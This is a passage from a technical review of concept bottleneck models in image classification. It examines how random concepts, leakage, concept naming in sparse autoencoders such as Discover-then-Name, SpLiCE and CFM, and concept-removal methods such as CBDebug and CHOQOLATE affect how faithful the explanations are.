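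A long list of strings doesn't guarantee enough independent rows. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. But each target score is the dot product of a text embedding and an image embedding, so the number of independent scores can't exceed the dimension of SAIL's embeddings. Training also penalized the final layer's weights. Both limits may help explain why the linear CBM got 88.0 per cent with sensible concepts and not the full 91.3.

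Tapli and colleagues conclude that such a model doesn't use its concept layer at all. This is too strong, since the class scores depend on the concept scores and a user can still change a prediction by changing the concept scores. The experiment shows that accuracy hardly depends on what the concepts are called, but not that the scores for sensible concepts are wrong.

### Random directions instead of names

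A random string still passes through a text encoder, which might weakly associate it with some meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues removed the text. They filled $W_c$ with random numbers, scaled each row to length 1, and trained only the final layer. On CIFAR-100, with features from CLIP's ResNet-50, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. CBMs of the same size with named concepts did only marginally better, whether the names came from GPT, ConceptNet or Broden. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements.

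They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the image features from the random scores. The decoder's error fell steadily as the number of directions grew, which supports the explanation that the scores preserve the features and the final layer recovers the class from them.

Srivastava and colleagues derived how fast the gap should close. Suppose that a linear classifier on the features uses the weight vector *w*, and that a second classifier tries to reproduce its output from *k* random scores. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction, the expected squared error is at most

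$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

when *k* is less than *d*, and zero otherwise. The factor 1 − *k*/*d* is the average share of *w*'s squared length that lies outside the space spanned by the random directions. With 1,024 features, it is 0.75 for 256 directions and 0.25 for 768. Accuracy can recover sooner, because the right class only has to score highest.

Fewer than *d* directions can be enough if the features don't use all their dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider features that lie in a flat *m*-dimensional subspace with basis *U*. If *P* holds the random directions and *c* is the resulting score vector, then

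$$f(x)=U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. This recovers the features exactly from *m* random scores, however large *d* is. Features that lie near a curved surface of low dimension also need relatively few directions, but recovering the class from them may require a nonlinear classifier.

Yan, Wang and colleagues had already found a similar result with real words in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). Their classifier using 512 random words identified CUB birds as accurately as one using 512 attributes from GPT-3. They took this as a reason to use short lists of well-chosen attributes.

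Splitting the decision into steps also limits how accurate a classifier can be with random concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own concepts, so the classifier can't combine all the scores at once. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy with random concepts was 75 per cent, lower than that of an ordinary CBM with the same number of concepts. But guessing would give 10 per cent, so the classifier still got a great deal of information from the random concepts' scores.

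### What happens when a concept is deleted

These results mean that a classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the model detects the concepts on its list. If a list that includes "tail" classifies cats well, the scores contain information about cats, but this doesn't show that the model detects tails, because the scores for a long enough list of random strings would contain that information too.

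Random strings can also undo the deletion of a concept. Suppose the two-feature classifier has a third concept, "tail", with the score $f_1-f_2$. The score is high for every cat, including cats whose tails are out of frame, so the builder deletes the concept and refits the final layer. The weights 2 and −3 on the two strings then reproduce the deleted score exactly. The classifier makes the same predictions as before, although its explanation no longer includes "tail".

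Long concept lists can be highly redundant. The label-free ImageNet model computes 4,505 concepts from 2,048 features, so at least 2,457 rows of $W_c$ are weighted sums of the others. With an unrestricted final layer, a builder could delete those 2,457 concepts without losing any information. The actual model uses only a few dozen weights per class, so it might not recover a deleted concept's score exactly, but related concepts such as "whiskers" could replace much of it.

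If the builder deletes "tail" without refitting, its contribution disappears but the other weights stay the same, so any information about the class or background in the other scores still affects the prediction. Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generally reproduced the accuracy claims of Yuksekgonul and colleagues but not their claim that users can edit the model. This is consistent with the argument here, although a failed reproduction can have other causes.

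### Measuring leakage

Random strings are an extreme case of leakage. "Gsankm" has no meaning, so all the class information in its score counts as leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition. The same is true of the "wheels" score on images of cats and dogs. A leakage test could in principle flag a "tail" score that identifies cats even when their tails are hidden, but it would need true labels for whether each tail is visible.

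A low leakage value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four concept-based models, defined as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the class than the true concepts do. The average was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for ProbCBM and 0.002 for ECBM. Its value is close to zero because ECBM predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats bypassing the concepts in this way as a route for leakage.

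Concept scores can leak information even when they are correct. On Elements, the concept layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on true labels for the right kind of picture had a concept error of 0 but, by one published measure, a leakage of 0.56. The layer trained on abstract patterns had an error of 0.49 and a leakage of 0.41, so choosing the model with less leakage would have meant choosing the one with much worse concepts.

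### Entropy of a concept list

Tapli and colleagues propose checking a concept list before training a classifier on it. Their measure rests on the assumption that a good explanation is sparse, so a suitable list should give each image a few high scores and many low ones. They compute the vision-language model's similarity between an image and every concept, standardise the results, and keep the 100 highest. If $c_k$ is the standardised score of concept *k*, they calculate

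$$p_k=\frac{e^{c_k}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

and average the entropy *H* over all images. It is 4.61 if all 100 concepts score equally, and it falls as the scores concentrate on fewer concepts. A second version first averages the scores over all images of a class.

The table shows the first version. The relevant concepts are phrases from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 and the scene dataset Places365, and human-labelled attributes for CUB. The CLIP figures come from the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*.

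| Model and concept list | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| SAIL, Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| SAIL, random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |
| CLIP, relevant | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| CLIP, Roman law | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| CLIP, random strings | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the measure works well on ImageNet100, where the entropies of 3.660 and 4.504 correspond to 39 and 90 equally strong concepts. The difference is much smaller on CUB. With CLIP, the relevant concepts and the Roman law terms have nearly the same entropy on ImageNet100, and the Roman law terms have the lower entropy on CUB and Places365. These figures contradict the supplement's claim that the separation is clear across all datasets and models, though Tapli and colleagues do warn that a list has to be judged separately for each vision-language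 model.

They also tested whether entropy can identify bad concepts within a list. They made a list of CUB attributes and random words, with random words making up a quarter of it, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. According to the supplement, 17.9 per cent of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7 per cent when concepts were removed at random. But random removal should give about 25 per cent, so the figures may instead be the share of all the random words in the list that each method removed. Either way, the entropy method removed only about 1.3 times as many random words as random removal did.

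Entropy is even less suited to detecting that a concept such as "tail" is absent from close-ups of cats' faces. It is calculated only from the model's similarities, so if "tail" scores the same for a face as for a whole cat, the entropy is the same. When the calculation averages over each class, a concept can count as suitable because the model links it to cats, even if none of the pictures shows it. The tests with Roman law and random strings involve only irrelevant concepts.

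### A nonlinear concept layer

To prevent the two matrices from being multiplied into one, Tapli and colleagues replaced the first linear layer with two layers separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Accuracy then depended on the list of concepts. On ImageNet100, it fell by roughly 25 points when random strings replaced the GPT-3 concepts, and it varied more between training runs.

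The nonlinear layer also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts, from 88.0 to 82.3 per cent. Tapli and colleagues raised it to about 85.5 per cent through distillation, in which the final layer also learns to imitate a linear classifier trained directly on the features. They caution that researchers still need to check distilled models for leakage.

With meaningless strings as concepts, accuracy drops by 25 points to about 60 per cent, while guessing would give 1 per cent. Accuracy may stay this far above chance because the training targets themselves contain class information. Each target score is a linear function of SAIL's image embedding, so a perfect copy of the scores for enough different strings would let the final layer recover that embedding. The ReLU prevents a shortcut through the ResNet's features, but not this one. The drop may occur because random strings all get similar scores,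 so small copying errors hide the differences between them.

The nonlinear layer learns to copy SAIL's similarities, including any mistakes about tails, so it doesn't correct the score for an absent tail either. A list of typical cat features could classify cats well even if most of those features were out of frame, and this test would then count the list as relevant.

### Limiting the number of concepts per class

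Srivastava and colleagues restrict the final layer instead. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}=\frac{\lVert W_F\rVert_0}{C}$$

where $\lVert W_F\rVert_0$ is the number of weights in the final layer that aren't zero and *C* is the number of classes. They start with a strong penalty on the weights, relax it until the NEC is close to the target, and then delete the smallest weights to meet it.

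The table compares a random concept layer with the label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, the paper's own model, which uses labels from an object detector. The random layers had between 512 and 4,096 directions, at least as many as the image features had dimensions, so an unrestricted final layer could have matched a classifier without a bottleneck.

| Dataset | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average for NEC 5 to 30 | Label-free CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
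|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 77.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 47.2% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB | 68.9% | 73.4% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| Places365 | 17.6% | 28.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet | 41.5% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

Accuracy distinguishes named concepts from random ones far better with a limit of five concepts per class than with no limit. CUB is an exception, since the random layer beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. The image network for CUB had been trained to recognise the species in that dataset, so even a few random combinations of its features may carry a lot of information about the species.

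The limit also applies to each class separately, while a prediction compares classes. In the two-feature example, "cat" could use only "gsankm", with a weight of 2, and "car" only "qkfns", with a weight of 3. The NEC would be 1, but the difference between the class scores would again be $f_1-f_2$. The recovery is exact because there are only two features. With a thousand features, comparing two classes with five concepts each involves at most ten directions, so random layers do worse.

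A low NEC does make explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in several CUB models. This changed 49.2 per cent of predictions for the label-free CBM and 81.4 per cent for LaBo, neither of which had an NEC limit, but 0.12 per cent for VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5. A list of five concepts can therefore omit much of what determines a prediction unless the model uses only about five concepts per class.

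But the limit favours any concept whose score closely follows the class, whether or not the concept is visible in the image. In the same example, "tail" separates cats from cars on its own, because its score is high even for cats with hidden tails. A classifier restricted to one concept would have to use "tail" rather than either string.

The labels for VLG-CBM can create such scores even when the concept names are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced every concept name in the model with "bird" and a random word, as in "bird pizza". Each phrase took the original name's place in the species' concept lists. In the examples shown, VLG-CBM still predicted the right species from one or two of these phrases.

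This can happen because the detector looks only for concepts on the list for the image's own species, so a "yes" partly reveals the species. If the detector responds to the word "bird", every oriole can get a "yes" for a phrase listed only for orioles, and a single weight can then predict the class. "Long tail" could also identify orioles if the detector often reported tails that were out of view. False detections are common enough to matter. Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's attributes and found an average recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.72.

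## Concepts discovered in CLIP embeddings and named afterwards

Builders can also look for directions that CLIP's image embeddings already use and name them afterwards, instead of writing a list of concepts and having CLIP score them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a CBM this way so that its concepts would be ones that CLIP can detect. This avoids asking a language model for a list, but it doesn't remove the associations that CLIP has learned. For a photograph of a lagoon, the model's top concept was "canoeing", although nobody in it was canoeing.

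### Finding directions and naming them

The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Dreyer and colleagues used to trace false matches. Let *a* be CLIP's embedding of an image. The encoder matrix $W_E$ and a ReLU turn it into a long list of activations *z*, and the decoder matrix $W_D$ rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}a),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}z$$

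Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat a-a\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so the network describes each picture with a few directions. Rao and colleagues used 8,192 directions for a CLIP model whose embeddings have 1,024 entries. They trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a set of about three million web images, without the captions.

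Each direction *c* has a vector $p_c$ in the decoder, which is what an activation of *c* adds to the embedding. The direction's name is the closest word *v* in a vocabulary *V* of 20,000 common English words:

$$s_c=\arg\max_{v\in V}\cos\big(p_c,\,T(v)\big)$$

where *T* is CLIP's text encoder. (The published formula has arg min, but the paper describes choosing the closest word.) Finally, a linear classifier learns to predict the class from the activations, with a penalty on its weights. The autoencoder and the names stay the same for every dataset.

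On ImageNet, this classifier was 72.9 per cent accurate, compared with 67.5 per cent for a label-free CBM and 73.3 per cent for a linear classifier on the full embedding. Since random strings can also give high accuracy, this result doesn't show that the names are right.

### How names go wrong

The naming rule always returns a word, even if none fits. It named one direction "specified", although the pictures that activated it most had no clear feature in common. It named another "clic", which was among the five concepts for "landbird" when Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds.

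A direction can also be sound and still get a poor name because the vocabulary lacks a better one. Two directions that responded to different kinds of bridge got the same name. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each direction got the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. An explanation that cited "lisbon" would be wrong about the place, even though the direction had responded to a bridge in the picture.

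To test the names, they showed 22 people the images that most strongly activated each of 15 directions from the autoencoder and each of nine single entries of CLIP's embedding. The participants found the autoencoder's directions more consistent and better named. Directions further from their assigned word were less consistent, so a builder could discard those with no close match. But, like the user study of the label-free CBM, this study used only the highest-scoring images.

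A smaller test compared the named concepts with the labels of SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs with 102 attributes. The measure was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes in both the labels and the predictions by the number in either. If a picture has ten attributes and a model lists ten, three of them correctly, the index is 3/17, or about 18 per cent. The discovered concepts scored 18.3 per cent and plain CLIP similarity scored 22.0 per cent. Rao and colleagues note that they had not fitted the autoencoder to this dataset. Even so, the result does not suggest that the discovered directions are better than CLIP's ordinary scores at indicating whether a concept is present in an image.

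### "Canoeing" on a lagoon

The classifier labelled the lagoon photograph, which came from Places365, "natural lake". Rao and colleagues suggest that canoeing usually appears in pictures of lakes, and that either CLIP or their own model learned the connection. In a similar case, the classifier called an indoor bus station an airport terminal, and its top concepts included "plane" although no plane was visible. "Canoeing" was also one of the five concepts for "waterbird" in the Waterbirds classifier.

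The mistake could have arisen at any of three steps.

The autoencoder may have combined canoes and calm water into one direction. Suppose that water and a canoe each add a vector of length 1 to the embedding, at right angles. Two separate directions represent a canoe on a lake with activations of 1 and 1, while one combined direction represents it with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty is lower. The combined direction also responds to an empty lake, with an activation of 0.71 and a squared error of 0.5. With a penalty as small as the one Rao and colleagues chose ($\lambda_1$ = 0.00003), the lower penalty would outweigh this error only if empty lakes were rare in the training images. The autoencoder may also have combined the two concepts because it has a limited number of directions.

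Alternatively, the direction may respond to calm water alone, and "canoeing" may just have been the closest word, as "lisbon" was for a bridge.

The error may instead come from CLIP's image encoder. If it places images of empty lakes close to images of lakes with canoes, the lagoon's embedding already contains much of what a canoe would add. The autoencoder and the naming rule could then both have worked as intended.

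Testing the direction on matched photographs would help tell these explanations apart. A researcher could take pictures of canoes on lakes, make copies with the canoes edited out, and add pictures of canoes on car roofs. The researcher would then record the direction's activation on each picture and train a linear classifier on the original CLIP embeddings to distinguish lakes with canoes from lakes without them.

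| Explanation | Canoe on a lake | Same lake, no canoe | Canoe on a car roof | Can a classifier on the embeddings tell the lakes apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder combined canoes and water | high | medium | medium | yes |
| The direction detects calm water and has the wrong name | high | high | low | either |
| The embedding carries the association | high | high | probably high | barely |

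The set should include lakes that were always empty, or the classifier might learn to detect traces of the editing. The causes can also occur together, so real results may be less clear than the table.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the name is wrong, changing it to "calm water" makes the score faithful. If the autoencoder combined two concepts, an autoencoder with more directions might separate them. If images of lakes with and without a canoe have nearly the same embeddings, no method that starts from those embeddings can reliably detect the canoe.

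None of this shows whether "canoeing" caused the wrong prediction. Setting its activation to zero would test that. Rao and colleagues note that the photograph looked more like a natural lake than a lagoon, so the prediction might not change.

### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid the naming step by using the embeddings of words as the directions. Their vocabulary contains 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public set of web images. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average of each kind. If *z* is the adjusted image embedding and the columns of *C* are the adjusted word embeddings, the method looks for weights *w* that solve

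$$\min_{w\ge 0}\lVert w\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\cos(z,Cw)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of words with a nonzero weight. This asks for the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the image. In practice, the method solves an easier approximation, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words per image.

An ordinary CLIP-based CBM scores each phrase separately. SpLiCE weights all the words jointly, which can remove some false concepts. For example, let "lake" be the vector (1, 0) and "canoeing" (0.8, 0.6). If the embedding of an empty lake is (1, 0), its similarity to "canoeing" is 0.8, but "lake" alone matches it exactly, so SpLiCE gives "canoeing" no weight. Now suppose that the embedding reflects an association between lakes and canoeing and is (0.96, 0.28) instead. An exact match requires 0.59 of "lake"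 and 0.47 of "canoeing". With ε = 0.05, "lake" alone is close enough, so "canoeing" again gets no weight. It would get weight if the association were stronger or if the vocabulary had no word for "lake".

The method assumes that the embeddings of separate things can be added together to represent their combination. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding by a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. On ImageNet, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mixture, but the sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real embedding. For pairs of captions, the similarity was 0.88. Addition therefore only roughly describes image embeddings, even in this simple case.

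Bhalla and colleagues also used SpLiCE to look for spurious correlations in datasets. In CIFAR-100, they found that "woman" and "swimwear" were correlated, which they attribute to the many pictures of women in swimwear. If they are right, the swimwear is visible, so the concept is spurious but not hallucinated. But if CLIP also associated women in other clothes with swimwear, SpLiCE would overestimate how common swimwear is in the dataset. Someone would have to look at the pictures to rule this out.

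### Tying concepts to parts of the image

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies the autoencoder to each of the 196 patches of an image instead of to a single embedding. The patch vectors are first smoothed so that patches with similar content have similar vectors. The model, called a concept foundation model, has 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in each patch. It can show where in the image a concept is active. If "canoeing" were active on open water, a user would see the water highlighted and could reject the explanation. But the location doesn't prove what the model detected, because a patch's vector can contain information about the rest of the image. The heat maps used by CHILI have the same limitation.

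The autoencoder learns its concepts in nested groups. The first group learns to reconstruct the patch as well as it can on its own, and later groups add detail. This created a new kind of naming error, because a detailed concept's vector may represent only its difference from a more general one. For example, the closest word to a vector for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

To fix this, Wittenmayer and colleagues look for a general "parent" of each detailed concept. Concept *i* is a parent of *j* if *i* is also active in the patches that account for at least 75 per cent of *j*'s total activation. They then add the parents' vectors before choosing the name:

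$$l_j=\arg\max_v\cos\Big(p_j+\sum_{i\to j}p_i+b,\;T(v)\Big)$$

where *b* is a constant vector in the decoder and the sum covers all parents of *j*. With the vector for "potatoes" added, the name became "baked potato". The correction depends on finding the right parents. When the model GPT-5.5 judged 1,000 of the pairs, it found a clear parent and child in 376 and agreed with the direction in 300 of those.

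The paper also tests whether the named concepts are in the picture. For photographs from COCO, GPT-5-mini judged whether each image contained the ten concepts that a method ranked highest. It also judged ten concepts drawn at random from the same method's set, because some concept sets contain more common things than others. CFM's top concepts were present 42.8 percentage points more often than its random ones. The difference was 26.2 points for MSAE, an earlier nested autoencoder for CLIP, and 20.4 points for Discover-then-Name.

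Most of the top concepts could still be absent. If 5 per cent of random names fitted, 47.8 per cent of CFM's top concepts would be present. For all of them to be present, 57.2 per cent of the random names would have to fit, which seems unlikely for thousands of varied concepts. The test was also lenient, since the judge had to decide whether anything in the image "looks like" the concept. A judge that associates lakes with canoes might accept the same mistake it is supposed to catch.

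### Rating concepts for visibility and shortcuts

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, AAAI 2026) uses descriptions instead of the closest word to name the directions that the autoencoder finds. For each direction, a multimodal model, which processes both images and text, describes the pictures that activate it most. A language model then summarises the descriptions as candidate concepts and rates each from 1 to 10, giving high ratings to concepts that are visually identifiable, help to distinguish the classes, and are free of shortcuts such as backgrounds. In the paper's example of classifying birds, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3.

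This rating explicitly targets backgrounds, which the filters of Oikarinen and colleagues do not, but like those filters it applies to the phrase and not to individual photographs. The descriptions may also not come entirely from the pictures. In the paper's example, the model first identifies the bird's species and then lists the visual features that led to its answer, so it could list features it learned about the species in training rather than features in the picture. One of the top concepts for the passion flower was "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which contains the flower's Latin name.

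To compute concept scores, Gong and colleagues write the image embedding as a sparse sum of the phrases' embeddings, as SpLiCE does with words:

$$I=\sum_j w_j c_j+\epsilon$$

The classifier receives the sum without the remainder ε. It averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 87.38 per cent for a linear classifier on the full embedding. As with SpLiCE, a phrase can get a weight because it helps rebuild the embedding, even if the image does not show what the phrase describes.

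Thirty-nine volunteers rated explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visually identifiable, faithfully described the image, and were causally connected to the class. The full method got better ratings than both a version without the rating step and a list that a language model wrote from class names. The question about describing the image is directly relevant to hallucination. But a better average rating doesn't establish how often a concept was absent from the image, and many good descriptions might offset a few clear mistakes in the average.

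### Using discovered concepts to describe a dataset

In *ConceptScope*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) use discovered concepts to find biases in image datasets. They report, for example, that about 75 per cent of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15 per cent are underwater. Their autoencoder works on patch vectors from CLIP, and GPT-4o names each direction from the images and regions that activate it most. The analysis doesn't use these names, so a bad name can mislead a reader but doesn't change which directions the method flags.

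To separate features of a class from its surroundings, ConceptScope covers the region where a concept is active, and then covers everything else. If *P* is CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name, the two quantities for each image are

$$N=\frac{P(\text{whole image})}{P(\text{concept covered})},\qquad S=\frac{P(\text{concept only})}{P(\text{whole image})}$$

The method averages *N* and *S* over the images of the class, then takes the mean of the two averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a turtle picture scores 0.30, falls to 0.24 without the shell, and scores 0.27 with only the shell. Then *N* is 1.25, *S* is 0.90, and their mean is 1.08. If the score is 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 with only the beach, the mean is 0.82. The method treats concepts with unusually high values as part of the class and the rest as context. A context concept is a bias if its average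 activation for the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

With SpLiCE, a person has to decide that swimwear is not part of the class "woman". ConceptScope makes such decisions automatically, but it relies on CLIP to make them. If CLIP recognises sea turtles partly by the beach, covering the beach will lower its score for "sea turtle", and ConceptScope may treat sand as part of the turtle.

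Choi and colleagues tested whether the activations track visible concepts on six datasets with labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. For each label, they chose the direction and cutoff that worked best on training images. On test images, the directions had an average F1 score of 0.72, ranging from 0.83 for objects to 0.55 for emotions. Captions from LLaVA-NeXT averaged 0.58, and captions from BLIP-2 averaged 0.43. This is better evidence than ratings of top images, because the test also included images without the concept. But the test used the true labels to choose the directions, so it didn't check the names GPT-4o gave them. It also didn't cover parts that are sometimes out of view.

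The directions also located things better than the attention maps of the two captioning models. On ADE20K, which has outlines for 150 kinds of object and scenery, the directions had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.399, compared with 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.098 for BLIP-2.

In a test of known biases in Waterbirds and CelebA, the ten images that ConceptScope ranked highest for each bias all showed it. On three versions of NICO++, a dataset of objects in different settings, 72.9 to 74.0 per cent of the top ten images did, compared with 60.0 to 66.7 per cent for the best earlier method. These figures cover only the highest-ranked images, so they don't measure how often the activations are wrong across a whole dataset.

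Choi and colleagues also compare the activations with CLIP's own similarity to the labels, which they use in place of ground truth, and report a correlation of 0.71. This comparison would miss a mistake such as "canoeing" for an image of an empty lagoon if CLIP's similarity scores contained the same mistake.

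## Removing unwanted concepts after training

A builder who finds "canoeing" or "lake" among a bird classifier's concepts may want to remove it without starting again. Researchers have tried removing such concepts from the classifier's weights, its concept list, the image embedding and CLIP itself. On Waterbirds, three of these methods each raised worst-group accuracy by about 22 points. They all target things that should never influence the prediction, such as backgrounds. They don't help with a concept such as "tail", which should influence the prediction only when the tail is visible.

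### Setting a weight to zero

The simplest edit comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose post-hoc CBM lets a user remove a concept by setting its weight to zero. In one of their test cases, every training image of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test images did not. Thirty people edited the concept layer to correct such problems, and the edits helped in all 30 cases, according to a summary by appliedAI, a German AI organisation. The replication by Midavaine and colleagues did not reproduce the claim that users can edit the model.

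Deleting a concept works well only if no other concept's score contains the same information. Suppose a hypothetical classifier recognises waterbirds by the concepts "lake" and "webbed feet", each with a weight of 2. It predicts "waterbird" when the weighted total exceeds 2. CLIP's score for "webbed feet" is 0.2 higher for waterbirds than for landbirds, but 0.4 higher for water backgrounds than for land backgrounds.

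| Image | "lake" | "webbed feet" | Total | Total without "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Before the edit, the classifier follows the background. Removing "lake" reduces the landbird's lead over the waterbird on land from 2.0 to 0.4, but the landbird still scores higher, so no cutoff can classify both correctly. The edit also leaves all four totals below the cutoff of 2, so the classifier now labels every bird a landbird.

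*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two problems with deleting a concept after training. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may perform badly without it.

The hybrid version of the post-hoc CBM has another route for the unwanted signal. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear predictor *r* that receives the whole image embedding *f*(*x*), so the class scores become

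$$g(f_C(x))+r(f(x))$$

where $f_C(x)$ are the concept scores and *g* is the concept classifier. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP concepts, this raised accuracy from 60.0 to 69.1 per cent, close to the original model's 70.1. But *r* has no named concepts, so deleting "lake" from *g* leaves any use that *r* makes of the background unchanged.

### Retraining with the deleted concept as a guide

Enouen and Galhotra's remedy, CBDebug, uses the scores of the deleted concepts to decide how much each training image should count. It pairs every image's scores for those concepts with its class, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the classes. In the shuffled set, "lake" no longer predicts "waterbird". A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and if η is its estimate of the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

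$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Images that break the unwanted pattern therefore get larger weights. Only 1.2 per cent of the Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land. Shuffling the classes would raise that share to about 17 per cent, so with accurate background scores each of these images would get a weight of about 15.

Very large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that fit the pattern, for example by combining a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo. CBDebug then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images. Across the models and datasets that Enouen and Galhotra tested, this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26 per cent over the original model.

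CBDebug only requires the user to mark concepts as unwanted, and the user can keep a spurious concept that they expect to remain useful. But its weights are only as accurate as CLIP's concept scores. If CLIP gives "boat" a high score on pictures of open water, CBDebug will treat those pictures as if they contained boats.

### How *CHOQOLATE* groups concepts

In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a classifier from which concepts can be removed without retraining. They combine related concepts into a few groups, called nodes, instead of separating CLIP's correlated scores, such as those for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail".

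The scores first go through the usual rescaling to values between 0 and 1. Each node then combines them with a 2-additive Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average in which concepts can also count in pairs. For scores $u_1,\dots,u_p$, its value is

$$\mathcal C(u)=\sum_j a_j u_j+\sum_{j<l}\big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big)$$

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The minimum of two scores is high only when both are high, while the maximum is high when either is. A second layer of Choquet integrals turns the node values into class scores. The main experiments used eight nodes.

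Training uses only the class labels, so nobody tells the model which concepts belong together. Kazmierczak and colleagues explain the grouping with a one-layer version. Each weight $w_i$ comes from a softmax over adjustable numbers $\theta_i$, and the gradient of the loss for class *r* is

$$\frac{\partial\text{Loss}}{\partial\theta_i}=(\hat y_r-y_r)\,w_i\,\big(\phi_i-\mathcal C\big)$$

where $\hat y_r-y_r$ is the prediction error and $\phi_i$ is the score, minimum or maximum that $w_i$ multiplies. A weight near zero has a gradient near zero, so it hardly changes again. On COCO scenes, "frisbee" gained weight first in one node. Related concepts then gained weight too, and unrelated ones fell towards zero.

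To show how much a concept contributes to a node, the paper uses the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a result among its inputs. Here it is the concept's own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to:

$$\text{Shap}(j)=a_j+\tfrac12\sum_{l\neq j}(b_{jl}+c_{jl})$$

### One node before and after removal

To remove a concept, CHOQOLATE sets the concept's weight and all its pair weights to zero in every node, then multiplies each node's remaining weights by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The table shows this rule applied to "lake" in an invented node meant to detect waterbirds. The image shows a landbird on water, with scores of 0.3 for "webbed feet", 0.9 for "lake" and 0.2 for "long neck".

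| Term | Weight | Contribution | Weight after removal | Contribution after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| webbed feet | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| lake | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| long neck | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| minimum of webbed feet and lake | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| maximum of webbed feet and lake | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| maximum of webbed feet and long neck | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
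| **Total** | **1.0** | **0.59** | **1.00** | **0.275** |

For a waterbird on land with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, the node's value rises from 0.39 to 0.575. The waterbird now scores higher than the landbird. Unlike the linear edit, the rescaling also keeps the values in a usable range.

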